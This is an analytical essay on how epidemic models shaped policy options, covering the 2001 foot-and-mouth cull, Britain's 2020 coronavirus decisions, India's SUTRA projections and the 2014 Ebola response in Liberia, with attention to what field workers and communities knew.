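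The study usefully describes what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The researchers chose the countries and approached people they had identified as important, and in most countries they interviewed only two people. In three places they spoke only to modellers, and in two only to advisers or policymakers. They did not set out to interview the field workers or residents who lived with the resulting policies. They also excluded countries whose governments made little or no use of modelling, so the study can't show whether officials there considered more options or fewer. The list of mistakes paraphrases individual answers and gives no counts. The question's wording also matters, because people asked for their biggest mistake "in relation to the use of modelling" will tend to describe a mistake in how someone used it.

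### Doubts about community reports

Defenders of models can fairly ask whether officials would do better by listening to communities, since fieldwork takes time. In the invented outbreak, with 20 percent of patients isolating, the number of cases in a generation grows about three and a half times in a month. A rough projection available now may therefore be more useful than an excellent ethnography a month later.

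Reports from the field can also be wrong for reasons their readers don't see. The Trinity Challenge's *Strengthening decision making during public health emergencies* (2024) gives the conclusions of a meeting of teams that had won awards for work on pandemic preparedness. The teams describe community health workers who alter data to earn incentive payments, avoid a supervisor's punishment or keep their workload down. Some would rather report that their community is at low risk than draw attention to its problems. The teams work in this field and their account is plausible, but they don't estimate how common this is.

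Local leaders can also distort what officials hear. A village head who hopes the village will get a permanent clinic may tell visitors that everyone accepts the isolation centre. If he chairs a village meeting about it, the women who would have to nurse the patients may say nothing. An official who writes down "the community supports this" has then recorded only one man's opinion, and has less reason to go back and ask the women.

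Small samples are a further problem when officials want a number. Suppose interviewers ask 20 randomly chosen families whether a sick relative would isolate if the health office looked after the children, and ten say yes. A 95 percent range for the true share runs from about 27 to 73 percent, which in the model gives from about 789 cases in the sixth generation down to 18. School closure leaves 555, so the interviews don't show which measure is better, though they may be enough to discover that childcare is the obstacle. With 50 yeses from 100 families, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent, or 336 to 67 cases. Looking after children then leaves fewer cases than school closure across the whole range, assuming people do what they say they will. But if the village head chose the hundred families, the estimate is precise only for the kind of families he would choose, such as his friends.

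Critics reply that case data have several of the same faults. The altered figures that the Trinity Challenge teams describe go into models, where nobody can tell them from unaltered ones. Case counts miss people who avoid clinics, and they arrive late. Medley told the inquiry that the early British data were very poor and that SPI-M-O did not have data from all four nations until late April 2020. The nations also changed their definitions in different ways. Case data do have one advantage that a collection of rumours lacks. If a health service consistently records a quarter of infections, the total is far too low but the growth rate is right. The advantage disappears when testing expands or frightened families stop coming forward, and officials may need the rumours to find out that this has happened.

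### Better questions or different people

Critics and defenders agree on a good deal. Woolhouse told the inquiry that SPI-M-O lacked the expertise to assess harms to the economy, education and mental health, and that no official could say whose job this was. Medley completely agreed. He had been assured that someone was doing the work but never found out who. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025) that the inquiry's chair had found that advice lacked proper economic and social modelling. Both sides would like modellers to know more about the people whose behaviour they represent, and ministers to say what they are trying to achieve.

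Defenders and critics differ about why these things were missing. Defenders say the government left gaps in its instructions, and they want clearer aims and a wider range of models, preferably built before the next emergency. Medley had published work on modelling inequality before 2020, and he wants research councils to help make such models available for the next pandemic. Critics think the gaps come partly from modelling itself, because officials learn to ask for what modellers can calculate. An economic model would add the cost of closing schools to the comparison, but officials would not learn from it that parents were refusing isolation because of their children. Critics therefore want field workers and social researchers present when officials decide which questions to ask.

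## Did projections fix the options? Foot-and-mouth in 2001, coronavirus in 2020 and 2021

Critics say models narrow the options governments consider, and defenders say governments do that themselves through the questions they ask. This section tests both explanations against three decisions, looking at what officials were considering before the modellers reported and what they did afterwards. In March 2001 British ministers ordered the slaughter of livestock on farms next to those with foot-and-mouth disease. In March 2020 they switched from trying to slow the coronavirus to trying to suppress it. In early 2021 India's government relaxed just as a far larger second wave was beginning.

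### Foot-and-mouth disease before the university modellers

Foot-and-mouth is a viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries free of it work hard to keep it out because an outbreak closes export markets. Donaldson (2016), in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, recalls the response to Britain's 2001 epidemic. He ran the Pirbright laboratory, which confirmed the first case on 20 February. The agriculture ministry followed its traditional policy of stamping out. Vets killed the susceptible animals on infected farms, then traced and killed "dangerous contacts", animals they thought had been exposed. This policy suited a small outbreak, but the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* found that the virus had already been spreading unnoticed for three weeks.

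Ministers gave up one valuable option, an immediate nationwide ban on livestock movements, before any modeller had advised them. They imposed the ban on 23 February, and the virus is thought to have reached another 62 farms in the three days before it. Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reported in *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) that the ministry had considered an immediate ban disproportionate. The known cases were almost all in pigs, which farmers move around the country less than sheep. Mark Woolhouse, who would later attend SPI-M-O, estimated that a ban on 20 February might have cut the epidemic by a third to a half, although his model was still in development.

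The ministry's vets told ministers that stamping out would work. On 11 March, with 164 cases confirmed, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The next day the ministry's modellers reported internally that there might be 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total, and warned that vets might be unaware of two-thirds of the infected farms at any time. Staff in the field could see that the response was failing, but the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that clear messages about this were not reaching senior managers or ministers. So in mid-March the projections and the field reports both contradicted the official view that the disease was under control.

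### Three models and a cull

On 13 March the ministry began sending its case data to researchers at Imperial College, Cambridge and Edinburgh. The ministry's own team modelled the spread of the disease from farm to farm. Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh also represented farms individually, with their locations and numbers of cattle and sheep. The Imperial team, which included Neil Ferguson, used equations for a typical farm and its neighbours. These gave quick answers but did not distinguish a dairy herd from a flock of sheep.

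All three groups thought the existing measures were too weak. On 21 March epidemiologists warned of a worst case of about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May if nothing changed. They proposed rapidly killing animals on infected farms and on every farm within 1.5 kilometres, which they expected to reduce the epidemic by two-thirds. The ministry's modellers thought there could be 4,000 cases overall, and that faster slaughter and a cull of neighbouring farms might halve that number. Separate analyses by the ministry, Imperial and Cambridge found that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17 percent chance of becoming infected.

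The Cabinet Office discussed the proposal on 22 March, and the government made its decision the next day. Vets were to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and all susceptible animals on neighbouring, or "contiguous", farms within 48 hours of confirmation. The National Audit Office says these targets took effect on 27 March, while Donaldson dates the cull from 29 March. By then the Imperial team had better data and had cut its worst case from 1,000 cases a day to about 400. The revision shows how provisional the numbers were, though ministers might well have made the same decision on the lower figure, which was still about eight times the eventual peak.

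| Option in March 2001 | In the university modellers' proposal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Continue stamping out at the existing speed | As the baseline | Officials judged it too slow |
| Kill infected herds within 24 hours | Yes | Ministers adopted it on 23 March |
| Kill all susceptible animals on neighbouring farms | Yes, within 1.5 kilometres | Ministers adopted it on 23 March for contiguous farms |
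| Kill sheep, goats and pigs within 3 kilometres of infected farms in the worst-hit border areas | No | The ministry approved it on 15 March |
| Kill exposed sheep but keep cattle under close watch | No | Pirbright's experts favoured it; ministers partly adopted it on 26 April |
| Let a vet assess each neighbouring farm | No | Wales did so from the start |
| Vaccinate housed cattle in Cumbria | No | The government's science group backed it, but the government did not do it |

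Officials had begun killing apparently healthy animals before the university teams reported. On 5 March the ministry gave priority to culling farms next to infected pig farms, and it approved the three-kilometre cull a day before the first university analyses arrived. The modelling added a uniform rule and a deadline for culling every neighbouring farm.

The models are hard to blame for the loss of vaccination as an option. Woodward (2002), in *EFRC Submission to the Lessons Learned Inquiry into Foot and Mouth Disease*, says that his organic farming research centre had argued for vaccination alongside slaughter in March and April 2001. European rules allowed vaccination only in an emergency, and the ministry had never issued the instructions to field staff. Donaldson recalls that the science group, including the modellers, unanimously wanted to vaccinate 200,000 cattle in Cumbria and let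 them live. The National Farmers' Union and the food industry resisted, and the plan did not go ahead.

### What the vets objected to

Donaldson and his colleague Paul Kitching were the Pirbright experts on this science group, which the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, set up at the prime minister's request. Donaldson writes that he and Kitching were "spectators" for long periods while the modellers talked. The ministry's chief scientist also thought the group needed a fuller range of disciplines. But the group first met on 26 March, three days after the government had decided on the cull, so its make-up can't explain why ministers adopted the policy, though it may help explain why the policy went unchanged for a month.

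Both men accepted the 24-hour rule, which had worked in earlier outbreaks. They opposed the rule for neighbouring farms because species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The Imperial model also assumed that a whole herd caught the disease at once and gave off as much virus as possible until slaughter. Donaldson thought this greatly exaggerated the risk. He accepted the culling of exposed sheep, which often show few signs of illness. Cattle show obvious signs, so he wanted vets to check them often and kill them only if they became infected.

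The chief veterinary officer admitted that the ministry "simply ran out" of vets at the height of the epidemic, and in Cumbria it abandoned its patrols around infected farms. The Imperial team argued that patrols would inevitably miss cases, and in late March the team was probably right. Vets in the field also made mistakes. Laboratory tests confirmed 78 percent of their symptom-based diagnoses overall, but only 30 to 50 percent in the areas run from Gloucester, Worcester, Stafford and Caernarfon. However, a negative test did not prove that a farm was free of disease.

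Local people knew things that were missing from the data behind the cull. The ministry drew its maps partly from farm subsidy records, which were sometimes years out of date and did not always show where on a holding the animals lived. About a fifth of the affected farmers in Devon asked for a review. The ministry called off some culls after learning that only an empty part of the farm touched an infected one. Wendy Vere, a vet in the West Country, told a local inquiry that the policy was "carnage by computer". In a submission titled *Lessons Learned Foot and Mouth Inquiry, 2002*, O'Hare (2002), a vet who worked from the Newcastle control centre, called the cull of neighbouring farms unscientific and complained that temporary inspectors could decide very little.

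### Had the epidemic already peaked?

Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor made the best-known attack on the modelling in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006). They wrote that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the cull and warned that people can abuse models for "scientific opportunism". They put the death toll at about ten million animals. The National Audit Office counted more than four million killed for disease control and more than two million for welfare reasons, mostly because farmers could not move them. Its count left out many newborn lambs and calves, which may explain part of the difference.

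Critics later made the more damaging claim that the cull came too late to matter. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argued in *Destructive tension* (2011) that stamping out and the movement ban had brought the spread of infection under control seven days before the cull of neighbouring farms began. Blood tests on sheep from the three-kilometre cull found infection in only one flock. Thrusfield helped write both critiques, so they are closer to one dissenting view than to independent findings. In 2002 The Independent reported, in *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*, that a European Parliament committee had also drafted a conclusion doubting that the cull had curbed the epidemic.

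The dates give this claim some support. Confirmed cases peaked on 30 March, one to three days after the cull began. Infected animals take days to show signs, and vets typically diagnosed cattle two days after signs appeared and sheep five or more days after. Most of the cases confirmed on 30 March must therefore have started before the cull. Donaldson puts the national peak in new infections at 21 March or earlier, although analysts had to infer the infection dates afterwards.

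The cull could have saved farms even if the peak had already passed. Suppose vets cull 60 neighbouring farms, of which about ten would otherwise have become infected. If the reproduction number between farms is 0.9, those ten would lead to about 90 more infections before the epidemic died out, so waiting would lose 100 farms instead of 60. At 0.7, waiting would lose about 33 farms and the cull would be a mistake. The losses are equal at about 0.83. Neither side can settle the argument from the date of the peak alone, because it also depends on how fast the epidemic would have declined without the cull.

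Defenders point out that cases at first fell even faster than the Imperial model had projected. King told a parliamentary committee that the cull, though imperfectly carried out, had helped bring the disease under control. But vets left a seventh of the designated neighbouring farms unculled. If cases fell faster than projected with less culling than planned, other measures probably did more than the modellers expected.

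The modellers also tested how well this type of model predicted which farms would be infected. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, found that their model correctly identified only 5 to 15 percent of the farms that reported infection. One run of the model predicted another about as well, because chance largely determines which farms catch the disease. They concluded that this kind of model represented the epidemic reliably but that the human response was hard to predict. This is a reasonable defence of using models to compare national policies, but predictions this inaccurate for individual farms give little reason to overrule a vet who has just inspected one.

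### How local discretion returned

On 24 April the ministry's operations director in Exeter warned that people increasingly saw the policy as impossible to apply. Two days later the ministry let vets spare cattle and certain rare sheep after weighing their exposure and the farm's precautions against infection. By then there were enough vets for patrols. *Evaluation of the application of veterinary judgement in the pre-emptive cull* (Honhold, Taylor and colleagues, 2004) covers the results in Cumbria between May and September, and supports using vets' judgement to decide which animals to cull. Case numbers were far lower in those months than in March, so the study can't show that the same approach would have worked earlier.

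Wales had allowed vets to assess individual farms from the beginning because its rural affairs minister insisted on it. Discretion was therefore politically possible in March, though it may have been practical only where there were enough vets. In Dumfries and Galloway, officials carried out both culls more fully, and the National Audit Office credits them with quickly containing the outbreak. But Donaldson believes infections there had peaked on 16 March, before either cull began.

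Of the three decisions, the rule for neighbouring farms comes closest to having been set by a model. The National Audit Office says the government based it on the analyses that King presented. The idea of killing healthy animals did not come from models, but without them ministers would probably not have applied it to every neighbouring farm within 48 hours. The surviving records of this decision are thin. Farmers Weekly's *Broad backing, but key questions unanswered* reported that Iain Anderson, who led the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, could not find a clear account of how it was made. The Independent quoted him describing decision-making that March as "haphazard and messy", especially over the extension of the cull. Minutes of the meetings on 22 and 23 March and the ministry's requests to the modellers might show whether anyone had proposed assessing farms one by one, and whether officials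 rejected the idea because of the projections or because they had no vets to send.

### Britain in early 2020

In 2020 the options began to narrow well before the famous projections. Britain had planned for pandemic influenza, which spreads so fast that officials expected to slow it rather than stop it. Honigsbaum (2021), in *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, blames Britain's poor response partly on relying too heavily on models built for influenza. Influenza takes two to four days to cause symptoms, while the coronavirus takes five or six on average. The longer delay gives health workers more time to find an infected person's contacts before those contacts infect others, so influenza is a poor guide to the value of contact tracing against the coronavirus.

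The Imperial team also had a practical reason to leave tracing out of its modelling. Public Health England told Ferguson on 28 January that it did not have the capacity for widespread testing, and the team stopped modelling strategies that depended on it. In mid-March the government ended community testing and reserved tests for hospital patients. The lack of testing capacity came before the team's decision, so the model did not cause it. But after that decision, the team gave officials no projection of how many lives a larger testing programme might save, and such a projection would have been a reason to build one.

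Models played little part in ruling out some other options. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, declined to restrict travel as Italy and Germany had, citing advice that this would delay the virus only by days. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned in early March that people might tire of restrictions imposed too soon, a claim that had not been tested. Members of the behavioural science subgroup deny having given that advice, and on 13 March SAGE told politicians not to delay measures because of it.

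Projections did count against suppression, however. A SAGE paper of 25 February said that measures which were too effective would "merely push all transmission to the period after they are lifted". This is correct if nothing useful happens in the meantime. The argument leaves out what the country might gain from a delay, such as time to expand testing, learn to treat the disease or develop a vaccine.

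*Science and policy in extremis*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, traces how the initial strategy of avoiding total suppression abruptly gave way to an aggressive attempt at it. Birch thinks SAGE's main mistake was to rely too heavily on one set of "reasonable worst-case" planning assumptions. In his view, the problem lay more in how advisers used the worst case than in the modelling itself. A worst case in which most of the population catches the virus is useful for estimating how many beds or mortuary places to prepare. But if planners treat it as inevitable, they will mostly discuss how to manage the wave.

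### What Report 9 added

The Imperial team published Report 9 on 16 March. They had adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza and examined five interventions: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, reducing the contacts of people over 70, reducing everyone's contacts, and closing schools and universities.

With no intervention or change in behaviour, the report projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. (Honigsbaum gives 550,000.) Two inputs account for most of that number. If 81 percent of 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9 percent of those infected die, there are about 470,000 deaths. The rest come from the details of the simulation. The most effective version of what the report called mitigation combined the first three interventions. It would have roughly halved deaths, to 250,000, but patients would still have needed several times more intensive-care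 beds than the country had. The team concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which meant adding general distancing to isolation and household quarantine, and probably closing schools. These measures might have to continue, on and off, until there was a vaccine.

| Option in early 2020 | In Report 9's five interventions? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test widely in the community and trace contacts | No | The government ended community testing in mid-March |
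| Impose strict border controls | No | The health secretary declined |
| Isolate cases, quarantine households and protect over-70s | Yes | This was close to the original plan, which ministers abandoned |
| Reduce everyone's contacts | Yes | Ministers advised it on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March |
| Close schools and universities | Yes | Ministers closed schools to most pupils on 20 March |

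Within days Chen Shen, Nassim Taleb and Yaneer Bar-Yam objected that the model left out contact tracing. Report 9 did briefly mention that tracing would become more feasible once suppression had reduced the number of cases. Its caution about tracing was fair in mid-March, when infections already far outnumbered tests. The omission mattered more in late January and February, when ministers could still have expanded testing. Report 9 also assumed that 70 percent of people with symptoms would isolate and half of households would comply with quarantine. Sick pay or help with food might have raised those shares.

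Public-health practitioners could have advised on both tracing and isolation. *The model crisis* (Anderson, 2021), a history of disease modelling, describes the unease of specialists in testing, tracing and quarantine who felt that modellers had taken over defining the crisis. Local public-health teams already traced the contacts of people with tuberculosis and other infections. They could have told SAGE what staff and laboratories they had and how quickly they could train more people. They may not have been able to expand tracing fast enough, but their estimate would have been more useful than dropping the option from the modelling.

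Anderson also argues that talk of a crisis narrows people's options and pushes them to choose between opposites. Report 9 fits this description because it presented a choice between mitigation and suppression. In an Australian example he gives, modelling alone seems to have determined the decision. The country's chief medical officer went to bed before the Melbourne Grand Prix in March 2020 believing the race was safe, and woke to find that modellers had changed their inputs overnight. Officials cancelled the race within hours.

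Britain's change of course had other causes too. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March, three days before Report 9 came out, that there were several times more cases than officials had thought and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. Northern Italy had gone into lockdown, and China had shown that a lockdown could work. Honigsbaum writes that a World Health Organization report on China persuaded Steven Riley, another modeller, to reconsider what the public would tolerate. Ferguson told a colleague that before this epidemic he had not thought suppression "was really an option", and that China had shown it was possible.

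So the critics' case is stronger for February than for March. In February, influenza-based planning and projections made suppression look pointless. In March, after events abroad had persuaded the modellers to take suppression seriously, the Imperial team's projections helped show that the government's plan would fail. Report 9 was one of several influences on the lockdown, and it gave ministers a powerful public justification. To judge its influence more exactly, a historian would need dated copies of every version of the results that officials saw before 16 March, and notes of the Downing Street meetings that weekend. The January messages between Public Health England and Imperial would show whether anyone asked what it would cost to build the missing capacity.

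In autumn 2020, SPI-M-O was still sending projections, and SAGE advised stronger restrictions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government imposed only weak ones in England until a second national lockdown on 5 November. Ministers had acted rapidly in March but delayed in September under much the same advisory system, so its projections alone cannot have determined their decisions.

### Two official verdicts

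In October 2021 two House of Commons committees criticised the early response to the pandemic as too slow in a joint report. They blamed planning based too narrowly on influenza, groupthink among scientists and ministers, and overreliance on specific mathematical models. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which reported in November 2025, also found that all four UK governments had done "too little, too late". But it put more of the blame on the governments' lack of urgency, poor testing and surveillance, and misleading assurances from the health department. It praised SAGE's advice but found the government's objectives unclear and the economic and social modelling inadequate.

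The two verdicts are compatible, because scientists can do good work on the plan they are given and still rely too much on models that assume it. The missing economic analysis is a separate fault, and better use of epidemic models would not have fixed it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also says that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. This number comes from a model too, because nobody can count deaths that did not happen. It matches an Imperial College team's estimate that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model is right, an earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

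The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as they did a week later, after seeing more deaths on the news. It also stops at 1 July, so it doesn't count later deaths among people who would have escaped infection in the spring. Faster action would very probably have saved many lives, since infections were growing quickly, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain. The inquiry also found that milder restrictions, introduced earlier, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. This finding matters more for the range of options than the estimate does, because it suggests that delay had removed some of them.

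### India's reassuring model

In October 2020, a committee of modellers appointed by India's Department of Science and Technology announced that the epidemic had peaked in September and could run its course by February 2021 if people kept taking precautions. Its model, later known as SUTRA, used reported cases to estimate how many infections had gone undetected. Manindra Agrawal, one of the modellers, told Reuters that about 30 percent of Indians had been infected and that the share could reach 50 percent by February.

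A national survey of blood samples in August and September had found antibodies in only about 7 percent of people, and another around the turn of the year found about 21 percent. Whether 21 percent or half of the population was immune mattered for deciding how much to relax. If half are immune, an epidemic grows only when each case would infect more than two people in a population with no immunity. If 21 percent are immune, the threshold is about 1.27. Reported cases fell steeply, as the committee had projected, but caution and chance could produce a similar fall with less immunity.

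In January and February the government could still limit crowds, stock oxygen, expand genetic sequencing of the virus or vaccinate faster. The October modelling did little to help officials choose among these options, because it compared the effects of having locked down at different dates, or not at all. In November 2020 a parliamentary committee had already warned of a possible second wave and urged the government to secure supplies of oxygen. In late February Amravati district in Maharashtra went back into lockdown. Members of the government's own sequencing consortium later told Reuters that they had warned officials in early March about a more contagious variant.

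The health minister, Harsh Vardhan, nevertheless said on 7 March that India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic. Election rallies went ahead, and millions of people attended the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival. On 2 April the SUTRA modellers told an official to expect cases to peak later that month at around 100,000 a day. Daily cases passed 400,000 in early May, and the modellers publicly acknowledged that their prediction had been wrong.

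The evidence suggests that the government used the model to justify its decisions, rather than that a bad model caused the disaster. The committee had made its October projection conditional on precautions, so a government that was really following it would have had reason to discourage rallies. Ministers also had political reasons to declare success, whatever the model projected. The model may still have done harm by making it easier to dismiss the antibody surveys and the warnings about a second wave.

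To establish more than that, investigators would need the committee's briefings to ministers between October and March, the health ministry's record of when it received the variant warning, and the papers behind the decisions on rallies and the festival. The projection influenced those decisions if officials cited it when they turned down requests for oxygen or for limits on crowds. If it appears only in later speeches and press releases, ministers were using it to justify what they had already decided.

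## What did communities know that models missed? Ebola from 2014 to 2020

The records of the foot-and-mouth and coronavirus decisions show what ministers and modellers were thinking, but contain little about what the people affected knew. Two Ebola epidemics, in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 and in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020, provide better evidence because social researchers were interviewing people while the virus was still spreading. Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it, so transmission depends heavily on who nurses the sick and who washes the dead. Families usually make those decisions.

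### How the CDC projection reached 1.4 million

By 31 August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. To help plan the response in Liberia and Sierra Leone, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) put every patient into one of three categories and assumed each was infectious for six days. In the model, a patient at home without effective isolation infected 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in all, as in the invented outbreak. Patients in hospitals and treatment units infected far fewer, as did those who stayed at home or in a community building under precautions that included a safe burial if they died.

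| Where the patient is | People each patient infects | Share at the start | Share in the home-care scenario | Share in the treatment-unit scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.12 | 10 percent | 25 percent | 70 percent |
| Home or community building, with precautions | 0.18 | 8 percent | 45 percent | 8 percent |
| Home, without effective isolation | 1.8 | 82 percent | 30 percent | 22 percent |
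| Resulting reproduction number | | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The last row is the average number of people infected, weighted by the share of patients in each category. In the home-care scenario, 70 percent of patients are in the two safer categories by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January 2015. With these inputs, R falls to 1 when a little under half of patients are in the safer categories. But Meltzer and colleagues wrote that ending the epidemic required about 70 percent, and the United Nations' Ebola mission set the same target that autumn.

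Nobody had measured most of these inputs in West Africa. The modellers adjusted the transmission risks, the share of patients in each category and the number of imported cases until the model's curve matched the reported cases, judging the match by eye. Other combinations could have matched equally well. The home-care scenario depends most on the 0.18 for patients cared for at home with precautions. The closest earlier estimates were 0.5 from Congo in 1995 and 2.6 from Uganda in 2000, both with wide ranges. Putting 0.5 into the scenario gives an R of about 0.80, so the epidemic still shrinks, but 2.6 gives an R of 1.74, so it grows. The older estimates describe infection in the community generally, so they don't show that 0.18 was wrong, but the difference in results shows how much the scenario depended on whether families could nurse a patient safely.

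The modellers also had to allow for unreported cases. Their model implied that Ebola patients in Liberia were using 143 beds on 28 August, whereas experts put the number at 320. The modellers concluded that actual cases were about 2.5 times the official count, and applied this factor to Sierra Leone too. The ratio of the two bed figures is 2.2, and with cases multiplied by 2.5 the model implied 367 beds. The modellers therefore based the correction for both countries on a single day's bed count from one of them. They acknowledged that the bed count missed people whom full units had turned away, and that underreporting could differ between regions and change over time.

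The modellers expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, with the total doubling roughly every 20 days. At that rate, 8,000 cases become about 390,000 by 20 January, and faster growth in Liberia raises the total further. The model projected 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million after correction for unreported cases. For both figures, the modellers assumed no additional interventions and no change in how communities behaved. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, although theirs ran for nearly five. They also wrote that the higher numbers would become "very unlikely" once governments delivered the help they had promised.

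### Overprediction or an averted disaster

By the end of the epidemic, the three countries had reported about 28,600 cases. The 1.4 million projection is 49 times as large, and critics often cite it as a spectacular overprediction, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The projection covered two countries up to January 2015 and included unreported cases, while the final count covers three countries up to 2016 and includes only reported ones. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) makes a fairer comparison, between the original projection without its correction for unreported cases and the cases reported by 27 December 2014.

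| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model's projection was 28 times too high for Liberia but too low for Sierra Leone, which had about a quarter more cases than projected. The model had done well over a couple of weeks, when it was off by 9 percent for Liberia's reported total and 8 percent for Sierra Leone's.

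CDC defends the 1.4 million figure by saying it was never a forecast. Its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the first estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted to slow the disease, and lists what people had done since, including opening treatment units, handing out home-care kits and educating communities. CDC certainly meant the projection to prompt action. When the agency released it on 23 September, its director, Tom Frieden, told reporters that a surge in effort "can break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*.

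The dates make it hard to credit the published projection with Liberia's recovery. Weekly cases there peaked at around 600 in mid-September, before the projection was released. People typically fall ill about six days after infection, so transmission must have begun to slow even earlier. The American government and international organisations had also announced their main commitments before the release, although officials may have seen the results in advance. The projection may well have kept money and staff flowing afterwards, which could have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in mid-November. But the warning also covered Sierra Leone, and the country's case total was still above the projection at the end of the year, so the warning can't have been enough by itself.

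Both readings leave out the possibility that people in Liberia changed their behaviour before most of the outside help arrived. The first limitation Meltzer and colleagues list is that a "spontaneous change" in contact with the sick or in burials could alter the epidemic's course. A projection that assumes no such change is useful for showing what is at stake, but it is not a plausible description of how people will act for five months while their neighbours are dying.

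### Treatment units without patients

The consequences for planning were expensive. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment units built by the American military in Liberia had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients, and that nine of the units had treated none. The units had begun opening in November, and by the end of December Liberia's caseload had fallen to 100 to 150 a week, including suspected cases.

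Ordering the beds in September was reasonable. Hospitals were turning patients away, building takes weeks, and CDC's projections showed the epidemic's peak roughly tripling with each month's delay in getting patients into treatment units. An empty unit also does much less harm than a shortage of beds during an epidemic. Opening one unit after another is harder to defend, because cases had been falling noticeably since mid-October. Officials would have needed to decide in advance how far cases had to fall before they stopped building and spent the money on something else.

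The model was not the only reason for the emphasis on beds. In its home-care scenario, 45 percent of patients would be at home or in community buildings and only 25 percent in treatment units, so it included the community's option, unlike the invented model that left out childcare. But the share receiving safer home care had to rise from 8 percent to 45 percent in four months, and Meltzer and colleagues said that they had not considered the logistics. Beds have a price and a construction schedule, but the modellers could not say what would move a family in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, from the third category into the second.

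### What Monrovia's community leaders asked for

The Liberian government and WHO were gathering evidence on exactly this while CDC was preparing its projection. From 1 to 20 September 2014, researchers held discussions with leaders of women's groups, youth groups, churches and neighbourhoods in 15 communities in and around Monrovia. Abramowitz, McLean and colleagues (2015), in *Community-Centered Responses to Ebola in Urban Liberia*, analysed the results. (They give the number of participants as 386 in one place and 368 in another, though 15 groups of the stated size, 15 to 20 people, would come to 300 at most.)

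Health campaigns were still explaining what Ebola was, but the leaders already knew. They said that people did not know how to "practicalize" the messages. They wanted to learn how to nurse someone without catching the disease, move a patient across the city, and deal with a body when the burial team never came. Campaigns told people in one message not to touch the sick and in another to touch them only with plastic gloves, which was little help to a mother with a feverish child. An elderly woman planned to make protective clothing from a raincoat and plastic bags, as she had seen a nurse do on television.

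They also explained why patients stayed at home. Callers to the hotlines got no answer. Some people had gone from one full hospital to another. Others had entered a treatment unit, and their families never heard whether they had lived or died. After one discussion, a researcher noted that only about half the participants were likely to call a health team or encourage a sick relative or neighbour to go to a unit. Answering the phones and telling families what had happened to their relatives would have addressed the reasons people gave. An official who blamed ignorance or tradition might have ordered more posters instead.

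Childcare was another obstacle. When parents died or went to hospital, neighbours kept their children in quarantine for 21 days, and participants said some babies and young children died there because nobody dared to look after them. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that mothers may have put off treatment for fear of this. The leaders proposed organising food and care for quarantined households, and wanted local holding centres where patients could wait for an ambulance. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* reports that focus groups in Monrovia also opposed a planned reward of five US dollars per reported case, but supported giving food to quarantined families. Food would ease one of the hardships of coming forward, whereas a reward addresses a lack of motivation.

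Community leaders knew things that the CDC model lacked, and the model could have used some of that knowledge. Their evidence could have helped planners estimate how many families might manage safe home care and what supplies they would need, but it could not have given the exact number of families. The researchers asked what people would do if Ebola came, so that nobody would have to admit to hiding a patient, but people may not act as they predict. The participants were also leaders, not a random sample of residents. The team coded the discussions in October, when cases were already falling, although the fieldworkers could have passed on the complaint about hotlines the day they heard it.

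### Burials and local learning

Paul Richards, an anthropologist who had worked in Sierra Leone for decades, argued in *Ebola: How a People's Science Helped End an Epidemic* (2016) that villagers learned by watching who fell ill after nursing a patient or attending a funeral, and changed what they did. Responders also needed to learn that a funeral settles obligations between families, so relatives who think a stranger will bury their mother without ceremony have good reason to hide her death. Burials became safer when responders allowed families to take part at a distance and local people joined the burial teams.

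The CDC model included burials, but only as part of the 1.8 people infected by each unisolated patient. That was enough to project a total, but planners couldn't use the model to decide whether to hire more burial teams or change how the existing ones behaved, because it didn't distinguish a refused burial from a burial team that never arrived.

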